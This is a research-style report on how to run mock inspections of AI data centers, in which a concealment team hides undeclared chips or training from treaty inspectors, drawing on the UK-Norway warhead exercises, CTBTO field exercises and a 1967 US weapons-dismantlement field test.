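# Mock inspections of AI facilities in which the host tries to hide a violation

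## What these exercises test, and why managed access needs a test

A mock inspection is a rehearsal of a treaty inspection. Some players act as inspectors and others as the host, the state or company whose site is inspected. In the exercises this report covers, part of the host's team secretly breaks the rules and tries to hide the violation from the inspectors. Arms control specialists have used rehearsals to try out inspections for nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. Some researchers now want similar exercises for agreements that would limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), under which inspectors would enter the data centers where companies train and run AI models.

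Suppose such an agreement is in force. Inspectors arrive at a data center whose operator has declared four halls of AI chips. They count the chips in all four, and the numbers match. A fifth hall is locked. The host says that it belongs to a customer, a bank, and that the treaty allows the host to protect secrets unrelated to compliance. That may be true, or the hall may hold several thousand undeclared chips. Inspectors standing in the corridor can't see the difference, and they probably can't hear it either, because a bank's servers also need cooling fans.

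A host that restricts access to hide a violation can cite legitimate security concerns. Shah and Feldman (2026), in an article about American and Chinese companies that lease space in the same building, warn that someone who gets inside a data center can plant a spying device or alter the hardware. Companies also have to protect their customers' data and their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Even a site's location or computing capacity could inadvertently reveal other strategic information, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

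Honest hosts will lock doors too, so a locked door is weak evidence of cheating. In a hypothetical group of 100 hosts, 10 are cheating and all of them close a hall, while 80% of the 90 honest hosts close one for legitimate reasons. That makes 82 closed halls, 10 of them at cheating sites. The chance that a host with a locked door is cheating is therefore 10 in 82, or about 12%, barely above the 10% that applied before the visit. Inspectors who called a violation at every locked door would be wrong about seven times in eight, but if they ignored locked doors, any cheating host could hide a violation behind one.

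Negotiators try to resolve this dilemma with managed access, which means negotiated limits on what inspectors may see, measure or record, meant to protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The term is established in arms control. *CWC treaty verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lists the contents of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where managed access has its own heading under the rules for challenge inspections. One member state can demand such an inspection at a site in another. At the fifth hall, managed access might mean that one inspector goes in without a camera, or that the team reads the hall's power meter and stays outside. Whether either arrangement would let inspectors tell a bank's servers from undeclared chips is a factual question that can't be settled by reading the treaty.

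A mock inspection can measure how often inspectors miss a violation, if somebody is really trying to hide one. The host team includes a concealment team to do this. Security specialists would call it a red team, a group assigned to defeat the system under test. A neutral control team sets the scenario, enforces the rules and keeps score, and its members know what is hidden. In a real inspection, only the host knows this, so nobody else can work out how often inspectors miss something.

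### What the inspectors would be looking at

An inspector needs to know only a little computer science. Accelerators, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in AI data centers, are chips built for the calculations used in AI. Operators mount accelerators in servers, stack the servers in racks and link the racks with fast networks to form a cluster. Cluster capacity is the amount of computing a cluster can do in a given time. One data center can hold several clusters, so inspectors can know a building well and still miss a cluster inside it.

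Companies use accelerators mainly for training runs, the long computations that produce or substantially change a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to produce outputs. An agreement might restrict training runs but not inference, although the same accelerators can do both.

The same GPU cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons, whereas the nerve gas sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Finding accelerators therefore doesn't prove a violation by itself, so inspectors have to compare what they find with what the host declared. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) sketches what a hardware declaration could contain: accelerators, ordinary processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and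 cooling systems. She models it on the itemized lists of nuclear material that states send to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but rates the idea as hard to carry out soon because no existing body could demand such a list from AI companies.

Who the inspectors work for also affects how much a host will want to hide. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) complains that AI writers mix up two traditions of nuclear verification. In one, the IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear program stays civilian. In the other, states check each other's compliance with limits they have agreed. Precedent suggests that a pact between two rivals would follow the second pattern. In the treaty data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed, bilateral agreements used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Under a US–China agreement, then, the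 inspector might well be an official of the rival government, which is close to the visitor Shah and Feldman worry about.

### What an agreement might ask them to check

The rule could, for example, cap the number of calculations in a training run, require a license for large runs, or limit the size of data centers. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the checking is the same whichever rule the parties choose. They consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months, and they divide the task of checking according to how a host could cheat.

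- **Accurate declarations.** The host says what it ran on its clusters, and inspectors check that it really ran that. A host could declare inference and carry out training. (Once inspectors trust the description, they still have to check that the declared activity obeys the rules. A host might openly declare a model and hope nobody notices that it lacked a required approval.)
- **Undeclared uses of declared clusters.** The inspectors know about the cluster, but the host has left some of its work out of the account.
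- **Undeclared clusters.** The host has accelerators that it never reported, either inside a known data center or at a separate site.

If all of these checks succeed, the only large-scale violation left is one made up of small violations across categories. Baker and colleagues conclude that a host that wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of getting caught, so the regime as a whole is roughly as good as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time, an undeclared use 80% of the time and an undeclared cluster 30% of the time, the regime's detection rate against a host that knows this is about 30%. An exercise that lets the concealment team try only one route tests only that route, so inspectors could do well in it and still be very poor at detecting violations by another route.

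### Hardware, capacity or a training run

For the concealment team, these categories come down to three things it might hide.

Undeclared hardware is the most familiar violation. The host has more accelerators than it declared and keeps the surplus in the locked hall, in a storeroom, or in racks labeled as something else. Accelerators take up floor space, draw power and give off heat, so inspectors can look for physical signs of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-tech form of verification in which international inspectors visit data centers, count chips and set up cameras to make sure that declared chips stay put. States could start this immediately if they granted access, but inspectors can count only the chips in rooms they can enter.

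A mock inspection of one site is little help in learning how to find a secret data center elsewhere. States would have to find it by satellite, through customs and power records, or with the help of an insider. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to frustrate that search, including building underground and pumping the waste heat into a large body of water.

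Hiding capacity is subtler, because the host lets inspectors see every accelerator but misleads them about what the accelerators can do together. Wasil and colleagues mention possible limits on a data center's total computing capacity and on its networking. A host under such limits might declare two modest clusters and conceal the link that makes them one large cluster, or pass off new chips as an older, slower model. The inspectors would then count the chips correctly but wrongly conclude that the host was within the limits.

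A host can hide a forbidden training run while telling the truth about all its hardware, either by describing the run as permitted computing or by leaving it out of its account. Walking through the halls will hardly help inspectors, since racks look much the same whatever job they are doing. Wasil and colleagues think that data center inspections could probably expose unauthorized training only if the agreement also required chips that keep logs of their activity. Inspectors would then ask for records or measurements of the computation, which also contains a company's most valuable secrets.

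### Could an agreement avoid locked doors?

The problem is smaller if fewer secrets are kept in the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that states keep AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, because inspections at a shared site carry a higher risk of leaks. It estimates that states could do this in one to two years. Separation would remove one of the strongest reasons to close a hall to inspectors, but it would not help the bank or protect the AI developer's own models.

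More ambitiously, computers might do the checking. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme in which the host's computers produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that each correspond to a piece of data without revealing it. A data center secured by both sides would later receive the actual data, confirm that it matches the commitments and test it against the rules, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. In principle this would end the conflict between openness and security, but the parties would first have to inspect all of the hardware involved and then keep monitoring it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which describes equipment that operators could add to existing data centers, also requires physical security, including inspection to ensure that the devices are wired and installed correctly. People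 would still have to inspect the site, both to check the equipment and to look for undeclared chips, since a monitoring device attached to the four declared halls would not detect chips in the fifth.

### What an honest host can and cannot show

The rehearsal is worth holding even if the fifth hall really does belong to the bank and everyone on the host's side obeys the rules. The host learns how much the visit disrupts its work and which requests its staff cannot accept. The control team can record disclosure, meaning the protected information that inspectors pick up, whether or not they recognize it as sensitive.

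Those findings can affect whether an agreement is reached at all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections were an obstacle to arms control during the Cold War. It adds that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. The paper's proposal includes a phase of trial audits and inspections at data centers, limited to the largest clusters and designed to protect trade secrets. Such trials can show whether companies and governments would accept inspectors.

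Exercises with an honest host cannot show whether inspectors would catch a violation. The detection rate is the number of violations that inspectors correctly identify divided by the number present, so it is undefined when there are none. The control team can still measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of compliant cases that inspectors wrongly call violations. But inspectors who reported "compliant" every time without inspecting anything would have a false alarm rate of zero.

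Honest and dishonest hosts also differ in which areas they close. An honest host closes a hall because it happens to contain a secret, while a concealment team puts the chips wherever the access rules give the best cover, then prepares a customer, a contract and a plausible complaint about privacy. Wasil and colleagues explicitly include such an opponent in their definition of a verification method, as a party trying to hide data centers or training. Baker and colleagues similarly require verification to work against states determined to conceal a violation. Access rules that have faced only cooperative hosts have not met that standard, even if the visits went smoothly.

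### Where things stand

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues called for red-team exercises on verification regimes as the first item on their list of future research. They wanted people to study how an adversary might get around a regime, describe the methods and develop countermeasures. Either paper studies or live exercises could do this. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed red teaming and pilot programs among the work to be done. They expected checks built into AI chips or attached devices to remain open to circumvention until that research had made substantial progress.

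Some testing of individual tools has since begun. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a bench test of whether the electric current a GPU draws can expose disguised training. The test had no inspectors and no limits on access. The closest thing to a contest against a host that is hiding a violation is the startup Lucid Computing's testbed, which has a government-funded red team, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a status report from Amodo, a hardware firm that is building its own pilot system.

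Neither of these is a mock inspection. Searches of the web, research preprints and news coverage up to early December 2026 found no public report of a full mock inspection at an AI facility, with inspectors, negotiated access and a host team hiding a violation. Someone may have held one in private, or published it under a name such as "trial inspection" or "tabletop exercise". The rules that such an inspection would test are also mostly unwritten. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international inspectorate for AI but leave how to put its access provisions into practice for future work. For measured results with real inspectors, one has to look to weapons inspections, as far back as a 1967 American field test that scored both secrecy and detection.

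## How an exercise with a hiding host is set up

Before the inspectors arrive, the control team picks a rule for them to verify, approves the host's declaration, secretly decides whether the host will break the rule, briefs each team and sets the limits on access. After the visit, the inspectors hand in a verdict with their reasons, the control team reveals whether the host broke the rule, and both sides get a score.

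Two series of nuclear exercises have tried out parts of this setup. In the UK-Norway Initiative, British and Norwegian specialists rehearsed how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could verify that another country had dismantled a warhead. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) rehearses searches for evidence of a secret nuclear explosion. Neither series was designed to measure a detection rate, so an AI exercise would have to add that measurement.

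### The rule and the declaration

The British and Norwegian planners invented a treaty between two fictional countries. Torland, which had nuclear weapons, declared that it would dismantle its ten remaining "Odin" bombs. It invited inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to verify the dismantling of one bomb. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the report by the project's independent observer (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo), describes how the planners also wrote histories for both countries and a timeline of Torland's nuclear program to make the scenario believable. The endpoint the inspectors had to verify was simple: dismantlement was complete once the bomb's pit, its notional nuclear core, was in a monitored store.

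An AI exercise needs a rule as concrete as that, such as "No more than 256 accelerators at this site," because the control team can count accelerators. If the rule were "No dangerous training," the players would spend the visit arguing about what it means.

Inspectors can only confirm what the host has declared, as Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) observe in their joint working paper. Luvania's inspectors used an information barrier, a radiation detector that hides its readings and shows only a green or a red light. It could confirm that a container held the declared type of material, but nobody could set it to check for a minimum amount unless Torland declared an amount. If an AI host declares how many accelerators it has but not which model, inspectors likewise have no basis for objecting to a newer, faster one. Before going further, the control team should check that the planned violation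 would contradict the declaration or the rule.

### The secret draw

The control team decides at random whether the host will cheat in a given round. The host has to comply in some rounds. If inspectors know that every host is hiding something, they can accuse all of them and never be wrong, and nobody learns how often they would accuse an honest one.

Honest hosts also produce suspicious evidence by accident. Nobody was cheating when Luvania's inspectors visited the Norwegian site in June 2009, but an employee who had not heard about the exercise pulled on a door and disturbed the seals. Imaginary camera footage, supplied as part of the exercise, showed what had happened. Other seals peeled off the painted walls. Inspectors who expected cheating could have taken either incident for tampering, and only rounds with a compliant host can show how often they would make that mistake.

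An even split between compliant and violating rounds makes it easier to measure both missed violations and false accusations, though real violations would presumably be rarer. The inspectors shouldn't know the split. Otherwise, in a six-round exercise, a team that had already found three violations could clear the remaining hosts without inspecting them.

The briefings have to keep the secret from more people than the inspectors.

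| Team | What it knows before the visit | What it must not know |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | The rule, the declaration, the access rules, and that some rounds are compliant | Whether this round is compliant, or how many are |
| Host's escorts and technicians | The declaration, the access rules and the secrets they must protect | Whether their own side is cheating |
| Concealment team | Everything the escorts know, plus the violation and where it is | The inspectors' private plans |
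| Disclosure observers | The access rules and the list of protected secrets | Whether there is a violation |
| Control team | Everything | |

Escorts are not told where the chips are, because they may give the location away, for example by standing in front of the door. This loses little realism, since a real host could also keep its escorts ignorant. The observers are not told either, because they walk around with the inspectors and could give similar hints. For the same reason, medical trials often keep doctors from knowing which patients received the drug. The concealment team has to work just as hard in compliant rounds, moving equipment in and out for the same number of hours. Otherwise the inspectors could tell from how tired the team looks whether the host is hiding something.

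### Access rules and the visit

The access rules should be in writing, and the players need to have read them. Torland and Luvania negotiated theirs during a first visit in December 2008. Their text left gaps, which the planners filled outside the game by writing minutes of an imaginary workshop. When the monitoring visit began six months later, many of the British players admitted that they had not read the minutes, according to Cliff and colleagues. The two sides had also agreed that Torland's staff would take all measurements while the inspectors watched, but after some misunderstandings the inspectors took them all themselves.

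Giving inspectors extra access by mistake can teach a useful lesson in a rehearsal, but it would spoil the result of a scored exercise, because nobody could tell whether the inspectors had succeeded with that extra access or with the access the treaty gave them. The control team therefore has to log every departure from the rules, including unintended ones.

Torland's controls on its visitors would mostly also work at a data center. Its staff checked identities, collected phones and watches, covered sensitive objects and marked areas as off limits. They issued numbered notepads and read the notes before releasing them. Luvania's inspectors had a room outside the high-security area where they could analyze data and write with few restrictions. These arrangements take time, and so does the inspection itself. Norway and the United Kingdom found that sweeping rooms for radiation was very slow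 and that placing and checking the many seals was also slow. An exercise that gives inspectors unlimited time will overstate what they can do in a real visit.

Somebody also has to keep track of what the inspectors learn. Torland said it was satisfied that the visit had not compromised its national security. Yet the same working paper records that inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, so some of them could take measurements unsupervised. Torland may have been right, but a host can't report a leak it didn't see. Inspectors can't be relied on to report leaks either, because they may not recognize a secret, and those who do have a reason to keep quiet about it.

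Independent observers have to record disclosure. They carry a list of protected facts, written before the visit, and note which ones the inspectors saw, heard or could work out. They should also question the inspectors afterward, because they can't reliably tell what someone read by watching his eyes. What the inspectors could work out matters because, as the two governments warn hosts, information given in reply to separate requests may become sensitive in combination. For example, a host that reveals how much power a room draws and which model of server it contains has more or less revealed how many servers are there.

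### Verdicts, reasons and scores

Before anyone reveals the truth, the inspectors write down "violation," "no violation" or "cannot tell," say how confident they are, and give their reasons.

Inspectors can make a correct accusation by luck. Suppose they accuse the host because an escort seemed nervous at the loading bay, while the undeclared chips are in a locked hall at the other end of the building. A tally of correct accusations would count this as a detection, even though the inspectors found nothing and other governments would be unlikely to act on an escort's nervousness. Written reasons let the control team distinguish this case from one in which the inspectors had real evidence and had ruled out the innocent explanation.

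| Truth | Inspectors' verdict | Entry on the score sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | "Violation," with evidence of the actual violation | Detection |
| Violation | "Violation," for an unrelated reason | Correct call without evidence, listed separately |
| Violation | "No violation" or "cannot tell" | Miss, with the two verdicts listed separately |
| Compliant | "Violation" | False alarm |
| Compliant | "No violation" | Correct clearance |
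| Compliant | "Cannot tell" | Unresolved |

The host's score depends mainly on whether it kept the violation hidden and how many legitimate secrets it protected. A host could do perfectly on both by refusing to let the inspectors in, so the control team also has to count the times the host refused a request that the access rules allowed.

The terms on the sheet need definitions before the visit, or the evaluators will end up fitting the definitions to what happened. CTBTO evaluators faced this problem while preparing for a large field exercise in Jordan. Their presentation called for definitions of words such as "timely" and "effective" and outlined a possible scoring system (Sweeney 2013, *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20*).

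When the control team reveals the truth, the concealment team can show the inspectors the hiding place and ask what they noticed there. That conversation may be more useful than the score. If the same inspectors will play more rounds, the conversation has to wait until the final round is over.

### What the UK-Norway exercises left untested

The rows for violations on such a score sheet would be empty for the UK-Norway exercises. Cliff and colleagues state that nobody practiced evasion and that the exercises were not about winning or losing. Their statement covers only the visits of 2008 and 2009, because they wrote before the third exercise, which took place in the UK in December 2010 (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012).

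In those visits the players practised negotiating, escorting, sealing rooms and following a container through a building. For safety, the two countries swapped roles. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear power, Torland, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the bomb's plutonium. The inspectors called Torland's cooperation exemplary. They reported high confidence that the declared objects had passed through the whole dismantling process, but none of their techniques could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place.

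The exercises did not test the inspectors' confidence against a host that was trying to cheat, so we don't know whether they would have noticed a swapped container or a doctored detector. Norway and the United Kingdom did identify several moments when a host might have diverted material or faked something. They doubted that a real host would take the risk, because it could not have foreseen those openings and they were unlikely to recur. That reasoning is reasonable for an improvised theft but weaker for a host that creates its own openings, for example by covering a piece of equipment and hiding a shielded container under the cover. The two governments identified covered objects as an unsolved problem. They also wanted a way to measure confidence, which a detection rate would partly provide.

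### The test-ban field exercises

The CTBTO's exercises go further in one respect by including a host that argues back. Once the test-ban treaty comes into force, a member state will be able to request an inspection where it suspects a nuclear explosion, subject to approval by the organization's Executive Council. The CTBTO has held large exercises for such inspections in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and now Namibia.

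One group of players acts as the inspected state. MacLeod, Gaya Pique and colleagues (2025) describe the strategy this team used in a smaller exercise in Hungary in 2024, in *realistic Inspected State Party as a required OSI integrated exercise participant*. The team offered differing plausible explanations for the event that had triggered the inspection, and it invoked the country's rules on private property. An AI host with a locked hall and a bank as a customer could do the same. The host can do this without breaking a rule, and the inspectors must then rule out several innocent explanations before they can accuse anyone.

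Organizers have not always prepared this team well. At the 2012 workshop that Sweeney reports on, Gordon MacLeod pointed out that planners had concentrated on preparing equipment for the inspectors and not for the inspected state or the control team. Later planning gave the other teams more attention. MacLeod and colleagues discuss how the organizers trained, equipped and resourced the inspected-state team for 2024. In *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, Summers and Bramnik's plan for Namibia includes courses for host-country experts and for the teams that don't inspect.

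The Namibia exercise went ahead. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) gives its dates as October 10 to November 20 and lists external evaluators among the participants. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that by October 16 the inspectors had started searching about 900 square kilometers for planted sites. According to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026), the area's soil is naturally rich in uranium, so inspectors presumably had to consider an innocent source of radiation. The organizers used artificial data and no nuclear material.

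On November 16, four days before the exercise was scheduled to end, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, described it in an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were taking part. An international group had written the scenario and placed physical evidence in the field, and separate teams played the inspectors, the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection. Floyd called the exercise very realistic. Searches up to early December found no published evaluation, so it is not yet publicly known whether the inspectors found the planted evidence.

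Even a good result would be hard to turn into a detection rate, because exercises are partly artificial. De Silva and Wicramasinghe (2025), in *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise*, consider some artificiality inevitable. Organizers choose a convenient location and make arrangements in advance that would have to meet strict deadlines in a real inspection. They also use injects, which are pieces of news or staged events that the control team introduces during the exercise. Summers and Bramnik planned injects for the Namibia exercise to "expedite, disturb or otherwise steer activities" so that it would meet its objectives.

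One of those objectives was to test many inspection techniques together, which gave the planners a reason to leave evidence that the techniques could find. A concealment team wants to leave no such evidence. Steering also makes sense in training, because it keeps 250 people from spending six weeks searching the wrong place, but if the control team steers lost inspectors toward a hidden site, it is partly responsible for the discovery. A scored exercise can still use injects (events the control team introduces) that add pressure without pointing inspectors anywhere. For example, it could have journalists "ambush" the inspectors, as the CTBTO's organizers did in 2012, but it shouldn't give inspectors a tip about the fifth hall.

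### How far the host may go

The control team must decide whether the host may break the access rules or only exploit them. A host that exploits the rules chooses which room to close, gives a plausible explanation and uses up the inspectors' time. Cliff and colleagues note that a cynical host might use health and safety rules to keep inspectors out of sensitive areas, and that Luvania's inspectors watched for small concessions meant to distract them from bigger issues. If the host may break the rules, it might open a seal at night, replay old camera footage or tamper with a meter.

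The same detection rate means different things depending on whether the host obeyed the access rules. If inspectors miss the chips even though the host obeyed every rule, the rules are too weak, the inspectors used them badly, or both. If they miss the chips only when the host breaks the rules, the seals and instruments are more likely to be at fault. The UK-Norway exercise would have been highly vulnerable to that kind of cheating, because the host supplied the equipment for the high-security area and nobody checked whether it was genuine. It makes sense to run both versions and report their results separately. Detection of a broken seal should also be scored separately, since inspectors who prove that someone opened a door may still not know what went through it.

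Time, money and staff matter as much. A concealment team with one afternoon and no budget will probably lose, making the inspectors look better than they are. Norway and the United Kingdom point out that a host has all the resources of a state and could exploit any weakness in the seals over an extended period. An exercise can't allow years of preparation, but it can give the concealment team the floor plans and access rules several weeks early, money for spare racks and convincing paperwork, and a few people who have run a data center. Any published result should list the resources the team had.

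The team that hides the violation should also be independent of the people who wrote the access rules, because those people are poorly suited to finding the gaps in them. Similarly, an independent team is to attack Lucid Computing's testbed.

### An illustration for an AI facility

The following design is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and the numbers are chosen for convenience.

A small data center has four declared rooms with 64 accelerators each, and the rule caps the site at 256. A fifth room holds ordinary servers that belong to a bank. In violating rounds, the concealment team adds eight undeclared servers with eight accelerators each, which brings the site to 320, or 25% over the cap. In compliant rounds, the team adds eight ordinary servers instead, so that the room looks just as full and the night shift lasts just as long.

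Inspectors may count the chips in the four declared rooms in every round. Only their access to the fifth room changes.

| Access to the fifth room | Compliant visits | Violating visits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inspectors stay in the corridor and question the host | 3 | 3 |
| They may also read the room's power meter for an hour | 3 | 3 |
| In addition, one inspector may enter for ten minutes without a camera | 3 | 3 |

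Six inspection teams each visit three times, once under each arrangement. The three arrangements can be ordered in six ways, and each team gets a different order so that practice doesn't favor any level of access. That makes 18 visits, or 18 working days at one a day. For each arrangement, the control team draws lots to decide which three teams' visits will involve a violation. A team may therefore have anywhere from zero to three visits with a violation, and it can't use its earlier visits to predict the next one. The teams may not talk to each other, and no team is told which visits involved a violation until the last visit is over.

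For every visit, the control team also plants ten new secrets, such as a customer's name on a label or a network diagram on a wall. Observers record how many the inspectors notice. In this version, the host may exploit the access rules but not break them. The concealment team has four people, three weeks to prepare and a fixed budget.

Varying the access lets the control team judge whether, for example, ten minutes inside the room is worth the secrets it reveals. A single arrangement would show only how well inspectors did under those rules. Cliff and colleagues wrote in 2010 that no exercise had tried to find the best compromise between what inspectors demand and what hosts will supply, although the American test of 1967 had compared four levels of access. Eighteen visits would be too few to find it, because with three violating visits per arrangement, one lucky guess changes an arrangement's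 detection rate by 33 percentage points. A pilot of this size could show whether the secret can be kept, whether the observers can keep up and whether the concealment team has enough to work with, which the organizers would want to know before paying for a larger exercise.

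## The 1967 American test that measured secrecy against detection

In the summer of 1967, the US government gave teams of inspectors different amounts of access to 72 bombs and warheads, 32 of them fake. It counted how many fakes the inspectors caught and how many secrets the inspections exposed. Few mock inspections have measured both.

The exercise, Field Test FT-34, grew out of an offer to the Soviet Union. According to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the United States had proposed since 1960 that both countries move weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses. The Soviets kept refusing, objecting among other things that this was not disarmament. In 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, changed the offer to meet that objection. The United States would give up 60,000 kilograms of uranium-235 (U-235),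 the isotope that makes uranium usable in bombs, if the Soviet Union gave up 40,000. Both would obtain the material by destroying nuclear weapons under inspection.

The United States would probably have to reveal secret information to convince Soviet inspectors that the weapons were real, and nobody knew how much. The agency and the Pentagon had a joint program to test whether arms control ideas would work in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* dates the program to 1963 and describes FT-34 as its culmination.

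### Forty real weapons and 32 fakes

No American plant handled every step of retiring a nuclear weapon, so the organizers used four working plants. Pantex, in Texas, took the weapons apart. Rocky Flats, in Colorado, recovered the plutonium, and the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recovered the uranium. Paducah, in Kentucky, disposed of the other parts. The test ran from June 21 to October 20.

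The 26 inspectors were military officers, one of them retired. They had some experience with nuclear weapons or chemistry and received ten days of training for the test. They formed two groups of 13, code-named LIMA and MIKE. Each group had a chief inspector, two teams of two and two teams of four, so the organizers could see whether bigger teams did better. Each group inspected two batches, each containing ten real weapons and eight fakes.

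The inspectors toured the plants and examined the weapons, then waited while the host's staff dismantled them out of their sight. Afterward they watched the explosives burn, looked at the leftover parts and checked the recovered uranium and plutonium. A host that could pass off fake weapons as real could hand over the promised uranium and keep its actual weapons.

Access came in four levels, and each level included everything allowed at the one below.

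| Level | What inspectors could do with a weapon | Fake that should fail at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Weigh it and measure the outside, with tape over its markings and access doors | None |
| A2 | Look through opened access doors and run a Geiger counter over the surface | Practice bomb with a ball of plutonium hung in foam plastic |
| A3 | Take photographs, and use neutron counters and gamma spectrometers to identify the radioactive material | Ordinary artillery shell with a uranium bar inside |
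| A4 | Study X-ray images | Bomb with steel ballast in place of its second stage |

The fourth type of fake was a mock warhead in a training version of the Hawk missile. The planners built it to pass inspection at every level, including X-rays. If the test had gone as planned, inspectors would have caught no fakes at A1, a quarter at A2, half at A3 and three-quarters at A4.

### What the inspectors caught

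Inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake. These were their average results and the number of classified items exposed at each level over the whole exercise, including the plant tours and laboratory work.

| Level | Fakes called fake | Planners' expectation | Real weapons called real | All calls correct | Classified items exposed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
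| A1 | 3% | 0% | 85% | 48% | 34 |
| A2 | 40% | 25% | 90% | 68% | 41 |
| A3 | 53% | 50% | 92% | 75% | 60 |
| A4 | 62% | 75% | 95% | 80% | 112 |

(The synopsis of the same document gives 49% and 81% for all calls at A1 and A4, probably because of rounding.)

At A1, the inspectors were correct 48% of the time, which was worse than if they had answered "real" every time. That would have been correct for 40 of the 72 weapons, or 56%. The inspectors called 3% of the fakes fake, but they also called 15% of the real weapons fake, so a weapon they called fake was more likely to be real. The agency concluded that many of the calls at this level were mostly guesses.

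More access clearly helped, although the differences between levels are less certain than the table suggests. At A3 the four-man teams caught 75% of the fakes and the two-man teams only 31%, while at A4 both caught 62%. The agency's analysts concluded that team size had little effect on telling real from fake. With so few teams, the gap at A3 may have been luck, and so may part of the overall rise from 53% at A3 to 62% at A4. The analysts found a significant difference between A1 and A2 but little between A3 and A4.

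Technical problems limited the inspections at the higher levels. Heat and humidity disrupted the gamma spectrometers early in the test, and ordinary weapon parts blocked some of the radiation the spectrometers were meant to measure. Some inspectors could read a normal spectrum but could not interpret an unusual one. The X-rays did not show the second stage of some weapons. No team correctly identified all 18 weapons in a batch at any level; the best identified 17 and the worst seven.

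The false alarms would also have caused trouble under a treaty. Suppose an honest host presents ten real weapons and the inspectors' mistakes are independent. At A1, with a 15% false alarm rate, the host has about an 80% chance of being falsely accused at least once. At A4 the chance is still about 40%.

### What the inspectors could learn

Classification specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, attended every inspection and recorded the secrets on view. They also searched the inspectors' sketches, photographs and notes for secrets the inspectors had recorded without realizing it. On average, the inspectors captured 56% of the exposed secrets. A host should probably worry about all of them, since a foreign government could send inspectors who know better what to look for.

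The count of 112 includes some secrets more than once, because inspectors could learn the same fact in different places. When each secret is counted once, the lowest level of access exposed 33 and the high-access inspections exposed 60. The number of different secrets therefore less than doubled, although the raw count more than tripled.

Of the 34 secrets exposed at A1, 21 came from touring the plants and only two from examining the weapons themselves. Empty shipping containers, which were unclassified on their own, let inspectors work out the dimensions of a bomb's nuclear core and that some weapons used gas to boost their yield. Tools built for a particular weapon revealed the size of its parts. The length of an antenna on one weapon revealed the frequency of the radar that triggered the weapon.

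One team picked up a tiny sample of radioactive material in an area where workers had dismantled nuclear assemblies, and analysis revealed a classified fact. The synopsis calls the area "cleaned," but according to the main text, workers had done only the cleaning that normal operations required. The agency warned that dust could stick to an inspector's shoes or clothes without an escort noticing. Four decades later, the hosts in the UK-Norway exercise searched inspectors and made them change their clothes. Cliff and colleagues report that the hosts also kept out tissues, although several inspectors had bad colds.

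The X-rays at A4 exposed far more classified items than anything else, adding 52 to the count, while the share of fakes caught rose by nine percentage points. A month after the test, Atomic Energy Commission staff complained in the memo *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1967) that X-rays had revealed a great deal of design information without assuring anyone that the weapons were real.

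Counting secrets gives a radar frequency the same weight as the layout of a hydrogen bomb, so the agency also asked anonymous experts to score how much the information would be worth to a foreign country. Their average scores were 8.6 for A1, 18.1 for A2, 27.4 for A3 and 97.2 for A4. The experts thought a close look at the outside of the weapons would be worth more than learning where the radioactive material sat inside, even though much of what inspectors could see outside was unclassified. They also thought the Soviet Union would gain more from the X-rays than from learning which isotopes the weapons contained, while a country without nuclear weapons would gain more from learning the isotopes.

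### Full access, on paper

After the field test, the agency gave five three-man teams from the commission's laboratories a booklet describing the nine types of real and fake weapon. The booklet listed what an inspector would learn at each level of access. It added a fifth level that nobody had tried in the field, A5, which would give the inspector complete access while the host took the weapon apart.

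At A5, every call was correct. Some participants were still only 99% sure that the weapons would explode with full force, because a small error in a critical dimension could reduce the yield and might not show up in an inspector's measurements. The commission's staff thought nobody could be certain that a weapon was real without firing it, and they did not consider firing weapons a reasonable inspection method.

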